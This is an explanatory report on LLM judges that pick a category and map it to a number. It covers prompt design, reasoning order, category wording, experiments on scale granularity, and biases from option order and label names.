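# LLM judges that choose a category: mapping A/B/C to numbers, reasoning before the choice, and reliability

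## What a categorical judge scorer is and where it came from

A categorical judge scorer is software that uses a language model to grade text. It shows the model a text and a short list of grades, asks it to pick one, and converts the chosen grade to a number using a fixed table. Developers use these scorers to test chatbots, summarisers and other systems whose output has no single correct wording, often because there is more output than people have time to read.

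In this report, the *judge* is the language model that does the grading, and the *submission* is the text it grades. A *category* is a grade together with its description, and its *label* is the letter, word or number that stands for it in the prompt. The *choice scores* are the table that assigns a number to each category. The wider practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge", which OpenAI's *Building an LLM-as-a-judge evaluation to detect hallucinations with Braintrust* defines as using a large language model (LLM) to score the quality of answers.

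### One submission from prompt to number

Braintrust, which makes software for testing AI applications, gives a small, complete example in its documentation page *LLM-as-a-judge scorers and classifiers*. The prompt asks the judge to rate how helpful a response is and return "A" for very helpful, "B" for somewhat helpful or "C" for not helpful. The choice scores are A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0. Another setting makes the judge write out its reasoning before it answers.

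Suppose a customer asks a support chatbot how to reset a password, and the chatbot names the right menu but leaves out the last step. The scorer pastes this answer, called the submission, into the prompt and sends the prompt to the judge. The judge writes a few sentences, perhaps that the menu is right but the customer would still get stuck, and then chooses B. The scorer finds the B in the reply, looks it up in the table and records 0.5.

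It does the same for every other submission in the dataset and reports the mean:

mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Here s₁ is the choice score of the first submission's category, and N is the number of submissions. If the judge assigns four A's, five B's and one C, the mean is (4 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.65.

Braintrust's example also sets a pass threshold of 0.7. B scores 0.5, so only an A passes, and pass rates don't distinguish B from C. The printed prompt contains only the response, so the judge must rate helpfulness without seeing what the customer asked. Adding the question, which the template allows, would fix this.

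### Why a model does the grading

The older and cheaper method is to compare the output with a reference answer by rule. OpenAI's guide to its evaluation framework gives the example of asking what year Obama was first elected president. A line of code can check whether the output contains the reference answer, "2008". This works because the year is almost always written the same way.

String comparison can misgrade even short answers. Braintrust's *Autoevals*, the introduction to an open-source library of scorers, opens with an example that asks which country has the highest population. The reference answer is "China" and the output is "People's Republic of China". A test for identical strings fails that output. A looser test, which looks for the reference anywhere in the output, passes it but would also pass "any country except China". India has since overtaken China, so a judge that relied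 on its own knowledge instead of the reference could reasonably fail both answers. Measures of string similarity can also misgrade longer answers. Levenshtein distance, for example, counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another, and OpenAI shows a case where it gives a lower score to a response that a reader might well accept.

Some tasks have no reference answer. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a model that has to write a funny joke. The guide's solution is to ask a judge whether the joke is funny, with the instruction "First reason step by step, then answer yes or no".

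The same guide includes an example of a judge making a mistake. In a run from March 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 25 database queries, and a judge compared each with a reference query and marked 20 Correct and 5 Incorrect. One of the queries marked Incorrect was meant to find the professionals who live in Indiana or have carried out more than two treatments. The reference query builds two lists and merges them, while the submission builds one list with an "or" in the condition, but both return the same people. The judge was apparently GPT-3.5 Turbo too, since the run's configuration lists no other model, although OpenAI recommends grading with a different model from the one that wrote the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge by 2026 standards, so the case proves little about current ones. OpenAI also recommends checking the judge against human evaluation before running it at scale, which is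 still good advice.

### How the judge arrives at a letter

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI trained the base model of GPT-4 to predict the next word in a document, according to its March 2023 announcement, *GPT-4*. Judges produce their replies in the same way, one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text.

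When the judge is about to give its grade, A, B and C are all candidates for the next token. Their probabilities at that point are the *label probabilities*. Say they are 0.30 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.15 for C. The *most likely label*, or mode, is the label with the highest probability, here B, which scores 0.5. The *expected score*, or mean, is the average of the choice scores weighted by the label probabilities, here 0.30 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.575. A scorer that only reads the judge's reply gets neither of these directly. It gets the label the software sampled, which with these probabilities would be A in about three runs out of ten.

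How much chance enters the pick depends on a setting called *temperature*. If z is the raw score that the model computes for a token and T is the temperature, then the token's probability is

p = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely category. At T = 0.5 the probabilities in the example become roughly 0.22, 0.73 and 0.05, and as T approaches zero the software picks B almost every time.

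Developers often leave the temperature at its default. *Model Grading*, part of the manual for a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that providers often set this default to a value such as 1.0, so grades for borderline answers can change from one run to the next. The temperature is also hard to set with some current judges. When an OpenAI model reasons, the framework drops the temperature setting and issues a warning. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, reasons by default, so a developer who wants temperature zero has to turn reasoning off first. Even then, UK AISI cautions, some disagreement between runs can remain.

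*Chain of thought* is the reasoning a judge writes before it states its choice. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so if the judge has written that the customer would still get stuck, that sentence affects whether B or C comes next. The label probabilities therefore depend on the particular chain of thought, and a second run may produce different reasoning and different probabilities.

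### Free ratings and comparisons

This format is easy to confuse with two others. In a free numeric rating, the judge writes the number itself. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a grader that returns a number within a set range, along with its reasoning steps. The sample prompt asks for 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the meaning is somewhat similar and 0 otherwise. These resemble three categories, but the judge can still return 0.7. In a comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In an example from the Braintrust library, the judge reads a software issue and two possible titles for it, and scores 1 for choosing the first title and 0 for choosing the second. The software is the same as for helpfulness, but the mean is now a win rate against the reference titles, and one title wins even if both are terrible. Together AI, a cloud provider, separates the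 formats into three types of evaluation: classify, score and compare. Other terminology is looser. Braintrust's documentation calls a tool that returns a number a scorer and one that returns a label a classifier, yet the function in its library that turns labels into numbers is called LLMClassifier.

### OpenAI Evals, autoevals and Inspect

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and open-sourced its framework for automated evaluation with it (Fortune, 2023). The framework, OpenAI Evals, combined code for running tests with a public registry of tests. OpenAI had noticed that many benchmarks follow one of a few templates, so it published the templates it found most useful, including one for "model-graded evals". It justified this template by saying that GPT-4 was "surprisingly capable of checking its own work".

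Portkey's *Decoding OpenAI Evals*, which credits the framework's creator, Andrew Kondrich, for his input, describes how the template works. The judge receives the original prompt, the submission and, optionally, a reference answer, and must choose from a fixed set of options. The developer decides whether and when the judge explains its choice. Under `classify`, the judge writes only its answer. Under `classify_cot`, it answers and then explains. Under `cot_classify`, which Portkey lists as recommended, it reasons before answering.

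A model writes from left to right, so only reasoning written before the label can influence the grade. `cot_classify` puts the reasoning first. `classify_cot` puts the label first, so its explanation only gives the developer a justification to read. Plain `classify` is the cheapest because the judge writes almost nothing.

The framework came with ready-made sets of categories. One set has five categories for how the facts in a submission can agree with or differ from those in a reference answer. Another, for questions answered from supplied material, has Y and N. A security template has "Yes", "No" and "Unsure". OpenAI also had a procedure for testing the judge. In its instructions for contributors, of which Spice AI hosts a copy, OpenAI recommends that each model-graded test include "choice labels", which are human records of the category the judge should have chosen. A second test, the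 "meta-eval", measures how often the judge matched the humans, and the result should be close to 1.0 for a good test.

Evals produced numbers as well as labels. The March 2024 run of database queries, for example, produced 20 Correct, 5 Incorrect and a score of 0.8. Scoring a category was already a familiar idea when Braintrust began its own library, autoevals, in July 2023 (the software index Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to the 11th). Braintrust adapted many of its evaluations from OpenAI's and says there is nothing particularly novel about the methods. It complained that existing frameworks made it hard to debug one output at a time or adjust a prompt, and that getting every measure onto a scale from 0 to 1 was "tough".

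Autoevals templates require only a prompt and a table of choice scores, according to Braintrust's *Interface* reference. The judge model, temperature and chain of thought are optional. Chain of thought is either on or off, so the standard options include only two of OpenAI's three orders, leaving out answering first and explaining afterwards. Each submission receives a score between 0 and 1, along with the judge's rationale.

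The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built the same design into its framework, Inspect, with different letters. By default, the judge reasons and then ends its reply with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A developer can switch on partial credit, which adds a P for answers that come close. Inspect converts C, P and I to 1, 0.5 and 0, the same values as in the helpfulness example.

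The prompt defines what "correct" means. One example in the UK AISI manual tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. A submission earns a C there if it pushes back on the user's false belief. By default, Inspect uses the model under evaluation as the judge, so the model grades its own answers unless the developer names another judge.

### The tools in late 2026

OpenAI is now retiring the hosted Evals platform that it came to run alongside the open-source framework. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would make existing evaluations read-only on 31 October and shut down the platform's dashboard and API on 30 November. The graders used for evaluations are being retired too. A later version of the timeline, in place on 18 November, kept the scheduled shutdown date and directed customers to Promptfoo, another evaluation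 tool. Graders for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a customer's own data, follow a separate schedule. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will stop the remaining customers from creating new fine-tuning jobs.

This affects users of A/B/C scoring less than it might seem to. In the hosted service's categorical grader, as OpenAI specifies it, the developer lists the labels and marks some of them as passing, so the result is a pass or a fail and labels aren't mapped to numbers. The notice also covers only the hosted platform, not the original open-source code, though that code had become inactive well before the notice. When Ecosyste.ms checked the repository in May 2025, the latest change was from December 2024.

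Inspect, by contrast, is still being updated for new models, and its manual uses GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 as example judges. Braintrust still documents its scorers, but the helpfulness example uses GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 11 December 2026. Anyone who copied it will soon need a new judge, and scores from before and after the switch will come from different graders even if the prompt and the table stay the same.

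The format has spread beyond these projects. Phoenix, an open-source tool from Arize, lets a developer write "relevant: 1, irrelevant: 0" and returns an explanation with the label. Amazon uses the format in Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. One judge prompt in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* documentation has five worded categories, from "Not at all" to "Yes", which Bedrock maps to the numbers 0 to 4. The judge has to fill in a field for its reasoning before the one for its answer.

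## Choosing and wording the categories

A good set of categories has exactly one that fits each submission. The descriptions refer to things a reader can find in the text, so two people who read a submission the same way give it the same grade. The set also needs a category for submissions the criterion doesn't apply to.

The helpfulness scorer falls short on descriptions. The chatbot that named the right menu but left out the last step could be "somewhat helpful", because the customer is closer to a new password, or "not helpful", because the customer still doesn't have one. Checkable wording would settle it:

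- A: the answer contains every step and no wrong ones.
- B: the answer contains some of the steps and no wrong ones.
- C: the answer contains no correct step, or at least one wrong one.

The chatbot's answer is now a B, and no answer can be two of these at once.

UK AISI's sycophancy grader comes close to this standard, since a reader can check whether a reply corrects the user's false belief or reinforces it. But no category fits a reply that does neither, such as one that asks what the user means. Defining the failing category as "anything else" would cover these replies.

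Some criteria are hard to word so that a judge can check them. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade research reports against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of decisions about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing things or going into depth. The grouping relied on keywords, so it is rough.

Even careful wording leaves submissions that reasonably fit two categories. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, work out what happens when raters must pick one anyway. Take a yes-or-no question about whether a comment is toxic. Let y be the share of raters who find only "yes" reasonable, b the share who find both answers reasonable, and f the chance that someone in this last group picks "yes". Leaving aside slips of attention,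 which their model treats separately, the share of "yes" answers is

y + f × b

Suppose 30% of people accept only "yes" (y = 0.3) and 40% accept both answers (b = 0.4). If those who accept both usually choose "yes" (f = 0.9), 66% of the human answers are "yes". A judge with the same view of the comment that usually chooses "no" when both answers are acceptable (f = 0.1) answers "yes" 34% of the time. The judge and the people appear to disagree about toxicity, but they differ only in which answer they choose when they accept both. In a test with five commercial models, the judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues selected after allowing for this effect.

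One remedy is to add a "Maybe" option and instruct the judge to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. "Maybe" should have a separate label from partial credit. A grade of B for "some of the steps" describes the chatbot's performance, while "Maybe" usually means that the question needs better wording. If one label covers both, the developer can't tell whether to fix the chatbot or the question.

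### When the criterion doesn't apply

Suppose a scorer checks whether a support bot states the refund policy correctly, and a customer asks about opening hours. Without a "not applicable" category, the judge must either mark as correct a policy statement the bot never made or penalise the bot for leaving it out.

Braintrust's "Allow skip" setting adds a reserved Skip choice. When the judge picks it, the scorer returns an empty score and leaves the case out of the averages. Braintrust's classifiers have a similar "No match" option. The developer still has to specify in the prompt when the judge should skip.

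Autorubric, the open-source framework that Rao and Callison-Burch describe, has a verdict called CANNOT_ASSESS and lets the developer choose whether to skip the criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose a judge gives ten submissions four A's, two B's, two C's and two "cannot assess" verdicts, with A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0. Skipping the "cannot assess" verdicts gives 5 / 8 = 0.625, counting them as zero gives 5 / 10 = 0.5, and giving them half credit gives 6 / 10 = 0.6.

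The judge should choose Skip when the criterion has nothing to do with the case, but not when the submission itself is the reason the criterion can't be applied. A bot that replies "I can't help with that" to a refund question has failed, and skipping that reply raises the bot's average. The prompt should therefore tell the judge to base the choice of Skip on the customer's question, not the bot's reply, and the developer should report the number of skips next to the mean.

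### The five factuality categories

Braintrust and Promptfoo both adapted the five-category set from OpenAI Evals. Promptfoo's *Factuality* page describes the five relations in the table below. The reference answer, from a Promptfoo guide, is that Paris is the capital of France and has a population of 2.1 million. The sample answers were written for this report.

| Label | Relation to the reference | Sample answer |
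|---|---|---|
| A | Subset: says less, all of it consistent | Paris is the capital of France. |
| B | Superset: says more, all of it consistent | Paris is the capital of France, has 2.1 million people and lies on the Seine. |
| C | Same details | France's capital is Paris, population 2.1 million. |
| D | Disagreement | Lyon is the capital of France. |
| E | Differences that don't matter for factuality | Paris is the capital of France and has about 2.1 million people. |

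The set mixes two kinds of category. A, B and C are about how much the two texts cover, while D and E are about whether their differences matter. If an answer differs in coverage and also in a way that doesn't matter, two categories fit.

OpenAI's *Custom LLM as a Judge to Detect Hallucinations with Braintrust* (2024), a worked example from its "cookbook" for developers, opens with such a case. A bot answers a question about returns. The reference allows returns within 30 days of purchase, but the bot's answer says only "within 30 days". This fits A (a subset) because a detail is missing, but it also fits E (an immaterial difference) because almost everyone would understand the same thing. The cookbook's choice scores make A worth half as much as E.

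Other answers don't clearly fit any category. "Paris is the capital of France and lies on the Seine" leaves out the population and adds the river. It is neither a subset nor a superset of the reference, doesn't give the same details, and doesn't conflict with it. That leaves E, which fits only if "don't matter for factuality" means "aren't false". On that reading, E would also include every answer in A and B.

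The answer "I don't know" makes no factual claim about Paris. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a judge that applies the category definitions literally could choose A. Promptfoo counts A, B, C and E as passes by default, so the non-answer would then pass.

The same default also passes answers that add false claims. Suppose an answer gives the capital and population correctly but adds that Paris hosted the 1936 Olympics, which were held in Berlin. The answer is a B and passes because it contains everything in the reference and contradicts none of it. This happens because the categories describe how an answer relates to the reference, not whether the answer is true.

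With Promptfoo's defaults, most of the overlaps do no harm, because only a contradiction fails and the other four labels score the same. They matter when a developer gives A or B a different score. An order of precedence helps, such as D if anything conflicts, otherwise C if every detail matches, and so on. Splitting the question is cleaner because each result has one meaning, though it takes more calls to the judge. A developer can have the judge check separately whether the answer contradicts the reference, whether it contains what the customer asked for, and whether it adds claims that the reference doesn't support. If the question was only about the capital, the Seine answer gets no, yes and yes.

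### The October 2024 cookbook experiment

The cookbook compares these five categories with a numerical rating, and the comparison is still a convenient argument for using categories. OpenAI took 629 questions and answers from the first 40 passages it loaded from CoQA, a public set of conversations about short texts. It then had GPT-4o answer each question confidently without seeing the passage. For example, when asked where a kitten called Cotton lived, GPT-4o invented a cottage on the edge of a forest with talking owls, while the reference answer was "in a barn".

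A filter meant to remove yes-or-no answers cut the set to 270. It dropped every answer containing the string "no", even inside words like "know" or "north", which probably explains why it removed more than half of the set.

GPT-4o, at temperature 0, then judged the 270 invented answers against the references in three ways. The formula (r − 1) / 9 converted each rating r from 1 to 10 to a score from 0 to 1. The correct score was always 0, so the closeness of a score s to it was 1 − s.

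| What the judge produced | Mean closeness | Mean score given |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 95.35% | 0.0465 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with reasoning | 92.10% | 0.0790 |
| One of five categories, with reasoning | 98.15% | 0.0185 |

Adding reasoning to the rating made 63 scores worse and 5 better. Replacing the rating with categories, while keeping the reasoning, improved 86 scores and worsened 5. OpenAI attributed the rating's weakness to the judge giving some wrong answers partial credit without being instructed to.

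These percentages come from average scores and aren't shares of answers judged correctly, although the cookbook's text treats the first one that way. The plain rating averages about 1.4 out of 10. The judge could have given a 10 to about 5% of the false answers, which would be alarming, or a 2 to about 42% of them, which would hardly matter. The category result is easier to interpret. A mean of 0.0185 over 270 answers is 5 points of credit in total, so the judge gave full credit to five false answers, half credit to ten, or some mix of the two.

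The larger problem is that the test set contains only false answers. A judge that always said "disagreement" would have scored 100%, and so would a rater that always said 1. Apart from one sanity check per method, the experiment provides no evidence about how the methods score correct answers. The cookbook gives B, the category for a superset of the reference answer, a score of 0 because the added material might be invented. But the passage says that Cotton lived in a barn near a farm house, so a chatbot that gave this fuller, correct answer instead of "in a barn" would have scored 0.

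The comparison also changes several things at once. The category prompt describes all five options, while the rating prompt doesn't define a 1 or a 10. The table that maps choices to scores gives a conflicting answer 0 however close it comes, which by itself removes much of the partial credit. A rating with the rule "anything up to 5 counts as 0" might have done just as well. The judge also had to fill in the reasoning field with the categories, while the field was optional with the ratings. No version used categories without reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the categories from an interaction with the reasoning.

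The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that making disagreement a named category with a fixed score of 0 removed most of the undeserved credit when a GPT-4o judge graded mostly blatant fabrications. OpenAI could have run the 629 true answers it already had through the same three scorers, preferably reworded so that they didn't match the references exactly.

### What the descriptions contribute

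Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested descriptions more directly, though with judges that are now old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rated answers from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with handwritten criteria and human scores. The full prompt included a reference answer and the criteria, which stated what to evaluate and described each score. Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores from 0.666 to 0.591. Removing the reference answer lowered it less, to 0.638, and removing both lowered it to 0.487. Llama followed the same pattern but fell further, from 0.641 to 0.346 without either.

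GPT-4o's scores were about as repeatable without the criteria as with them (0.909 against 0.908 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). So the judge's standard was stable but different from the human raters'. A developer who checks only whether the scores repeat won't notice that the descriptions are missing or bad.

The same study found that describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. This is a good reason not to spend days refining the difference between a 3 and a 4, but a weak reason to leave the middle category of an A/B/C scorer undescribed. A judge can place a 3 between two described ends because numbers have an obvious order, but the letter B has no such meaning until the prompt defines it. Descriptions also help developers interpret the results. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of language models, describes every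 score because its evaluators wanted to know what each one meant, even though they knew of evidence for looser rubrics.

More detailed prompts can still help newer judges, depending on the task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Their shortest prompt gave a one-line task and a scale. The longest described every point on the scale and added principles, a procedure and examples. For rating how positive a sentence was, agreement with people was about 0.96 with either prompt. For toxicity, where people agree less among themselves, the longer prompt raised agreement from 0.910 to 0.941. Because that prompt also included examples, the gain can't be attributed to the descriptions alone.

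In their other task, the judges marked answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer provided. Accuracy was 96.6% with the short prompt and 96.0% with the longer, more detailed one, but the longer prompt led the judges to pass fewer wrong answers and fail more right ones. Over 12,000 verdicts per prompt, the reported rates work out to about 330 wrong answers passed and 76 right answers failed with the short prompt, and about 249 and 226 with the long one.

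This is partly because the long prompt told the judges to check the reasoning behind an answer and to fail it for one critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible. A response with the right final value and a faulty derivation is correct under the short prompt and incorrect under the long one. The extra text redefined the category, and a team that adds such a sentence for clarity halfway through a project will see its pass rate fall even if the product hasn't changed.

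Adding examples to the criteria seems safer than elaborating on them, provided a person chooses the examples. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, concrete examples inside the criteria improved agreement between the judge and people. Having a language model expand the same criteria with qualifiers and examples lowered agreement by 15–20%, probably because the rewriting shifted the emphasis. Graded sample answers also help a little. On 819 yes-or-no decisions about students' chemistry answers, Rao and Callison-Burch raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% by showing it five graded samples, which corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 new errors.

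RULERS, the method in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), goes further by turning a rubric into a fixed protocol that requires the judge to support its scores with evidence from the text. On four benchmarks, it agreed with human scores better than the alternatives in most settings, and its scores changed less when the rubric was reworded without changing its meaning. The numbers on a rubric's levels also affect the grades, even when the descriptions stay the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested this by reversing the numbers and leaving the descriptions alone. The researchers converted the new grades back to the original scale and compared them with the original grades, using a plain repeat run as the baseline. The reversed rubric did not match the original grades better than the repeat run in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and every judge was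 affected to some extent.

### Two categories, three or more

While writing category descriptions, the Salamandra team found that five levels were too fine for some criteria. Even human experts found it hard to score accurately, so the team switched to two levels for those criteria. A good test for any scorer is whether the developer can write descriptions that distinguish neighbouring categories, because without them the judge has no basis for telling the categories apart.

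Agreement figures are usually higher with two categories, partly because the judge has fewer wrong answers to choose from. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on six criteria. It matched the reference label 87.0% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched 38–58% of the time, but came within one level 85–93% of the time. They warn against reading this as a ranking of formats. Naturalness (0.719) scored higher than factual accuracy (0.642) on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. These two numbers aren't strictly comparable either, because the version of kappa used for ordered levels gives credit for near misses.

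Two categories also aren't reliably better across studies. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, decided whether solutions satisfied 664 rubric items and agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of them (kappa 0.76). *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that AI agents act on, uses three levels, 0 to 2, and its judge matched psychologists' scores exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. The tasks differ too much to say that three levels are better, but agreement can clearly stay high with a well-specified third level.

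On Agent-ValueBench's three-level scale, the judge's most common error was to give full marks for partial work, scoring a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1. The average error was 0.09 points, so nearly all of the disagreements were one level apart. In an A/B/C scorer, the same error would turn B's into A's and make the average score too high. The boundary between A and B therefore needs the most careful wording. A useful rule from the benchmark's scoring sheet is to give, when in doubt, the lower score that the evidence can support.

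Yes-or-no verdicts work very well for clear cases but are much less reliable for borderline ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report an average accuracy of 96.5% for correct-or-incorrect judging, but most of the correct labels came from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on an item, the study used the majority verdict as the correct label, which settled 553 of 600 items. People decided the other 47, and on those the judges were right 64.4% of the time.

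The most cited study of longer scales is *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, each scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students did this in sessions about a week or more apart, so that they wouldn't remember their earlier scores.

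Li and colleagues then compared the average human score for each item with the average model score, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For two sets of scores on n items it is

ICC = (M_items − M_error) / (M_items + M_error + (2 / n)(M_raters − M_error))

M_items measures how much the scores vary between items, M_raters measures how far apart the two sets of scores are on average, and M_error measures the remaining variation. Unlike ordinary correlation, the ICC is lower when a judge is consistently too generous. If people give four items 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.77.

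The ICC between people and models was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The 0 to 5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks. The 0 to 10 scale did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions (0.570 against 0.517), and 0 to 100 did best on a test of sentence similarity. With 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

The result is also weaker evidence about the number of categories than it is often taken to be. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so they could give 4.5 out of 5 as easily as 9 out of 10. The study therefore compared ranges of numbers rather than sets of six, eleven or 101 categories. The students also changed scales when the models did. The male students agreed with one another noticeably less on the 0 to 10 scale than on the other two, so part of the dip there may have come from the students.

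With the newer reasoning models, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a small advantage for finer scales. After scores were converted to a 1 to 7 range, the average error was 0.51 points for whole numbers from 1 to 7 and 0.43 for 0 to 100. Some of that difference comes from rounding, because the human benchmark was an average of 10 or 15 ratings, such as 4.4, which a judge limited to whole numbers can't match. If the human averages fall evenly between whole numbers, even a perfect judge would be off by about 0.25 on average. On toxicity, what the numbers seemed to mean mattered more than how many there were. The 1 to 7 and −3 to 3 scales both have seven values, but the average bias was 0.13 points with the first and 0.31 with the second, probably because the judges read 0 as "not toxic" instead of as the middle of the scale.

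No scoring range is best for every dataset and judge model. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of dataset and small judge model, and each range was best at least once.

For a scorer with described categories, what happens to an answer after grading is a good guide to how many categories to use. Two are enough if B and C answers are both sent back for rewriting, but a third is worth describing if B answers go to a human editor and C answers are discarded.

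## How option order and label names change the choice

The order in which a developer lists the categories and the labels they choose both affect the grade, though neither should. Language models pick some letters and some list positions more often than others, regardless of which categories they stand for, so part of the probability of "A" doesn't depend on the submission.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, model this as a product of two parts:

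P(label) = prior(label) × fit(category) / Z

The prior is the model's bias toward a label and that label's usual position in the list. The fit is the model's estimate of how well the category matches, and Z scales the products of prior and fit so that they add up to 1. Suppose the fit for the password answer is 0.40 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.15 for C, and the prior is 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The judge then gives A a probability of 0.51 and B 0.38, so it will usually answer A although B fits better. If the fit for B were 0.95, the same prior would barely change the result. Order and labels therefore matter most for borderline submissions.

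This isn't the better-known bias toward the first of two compared answers. Here there is only one submission, and the grades move around it.

### Separating position from label

In an ordinary prompt, A is both the first letter and the first line, so a count of A's can't show which of the two attracts the judge. *PageRecall* (2026) ran into this problem with a system that chose D for 22 of 50 multiple-choice questions and A for only 8. D was also the last option. The way to tell the effects apart is to move one and hold the other still:

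| What changes | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default) | A: very helpful | B: somewhat helpful | C: not helpful |
| Position only | C: not helpful | B: somewhat helpful | A: very helpful |
| Label only | C: very helpful | B: somewhat helpful | A: not helpful |
| Both | A: not helpful | B: somewhat helpful | C: very helpful |

In the second row, every description keeps its letter, so any change in the grades comes from position. In the third row, every description keeps its place, so any change comes from the label. Three categories have six orders and six ways to assign the letters, so the full design needs 6 × 6 = 36 prompts.

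A model can be consistent when the option letters and order change together but much less consistent when only one of them changes. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to give the same answer when both changed. On a benchmark where it picks the better of two answers, it was consistent on 87.2% of pairs when both changed, 62.8% when only the letters changed, and 66.9% when only the order changed.

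### Letter bias in 2023, position bias in 2026

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models on multiple-choice exams. Moving every correct answer to A raised Llama 30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. To find the cause, they shuffled the letters so that B, for example, could label any line, and separately removed the letters and asked for the text of the answer. They measured bias as the standard deviation, across letters, of the percentage of correct answers a model found. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on a general-knowledge exam, it was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters.

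So the letters caused most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias. Using other labels did not remove it, as the figure was 3.8 with digits and 6.8 with lowercase letters. Some of the other models still had a clear position bias without the letters.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied letters and positions independently. They asked a June 2023 version of GPT-4 which of two sets of items was closer to a third. With letters as labels, it chose the set called B over the one called C 74% of the time, but it chose the first-listed set only 54% of the time. When they replaced the letters with symbols such as % and *, the label bias shrank and GPT-4 chose the first-listed set 73% of the time. Position apparently affected its choice more when the labels affected it less, so a developer who changes the labels to fix one bias should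 check the other.

The newer evidence points more toward position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the four answer options from Ukrainian legal exam questions but hid the questions, so the models' choices had little basis besides habit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 42% of the time and the first 8%, although the correct answers were spread fairly evenly. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the second option 59% of the time. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no preference and chose each position 20–28% of the time.

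Changing the labels changed the strength of Sonnet's preference for the last option but didn't remove it. On a 400-question subset, Sonnet chose the last option 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits. It chose the first option about 9% of the time with all three. This suggests that the letter D wasn't the main cause, because the preference would probably have mostly disappeared without it.

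These figures exaggerate what happens in grading, because a judge can normally see what it is grading. Even in the blind test, Sonnet used the content. The researchers moved the correct answer through all four positions, and Sonnet chose it 12% of the time when it was first and 65% when it was last. A model that ignored the content would have success rates that add up to 100% across the four positions, since it picks one position each time. Sonnet's added up to 143% and GPT-5.6's to 201%.

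### What happens to a rubric

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how the order and labels of the scores in the prompt affect grading. Five judges scored submissions from four benchmarks on a 1 to 5 rubric at temperature 0. The default prompt listed the scores from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. The variants listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or kept the order and replaced the digits with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. The table gives the share of scores that differed from those under the default prompt on the largest benchmark, BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 submissions.

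| Judge | Reversed list | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
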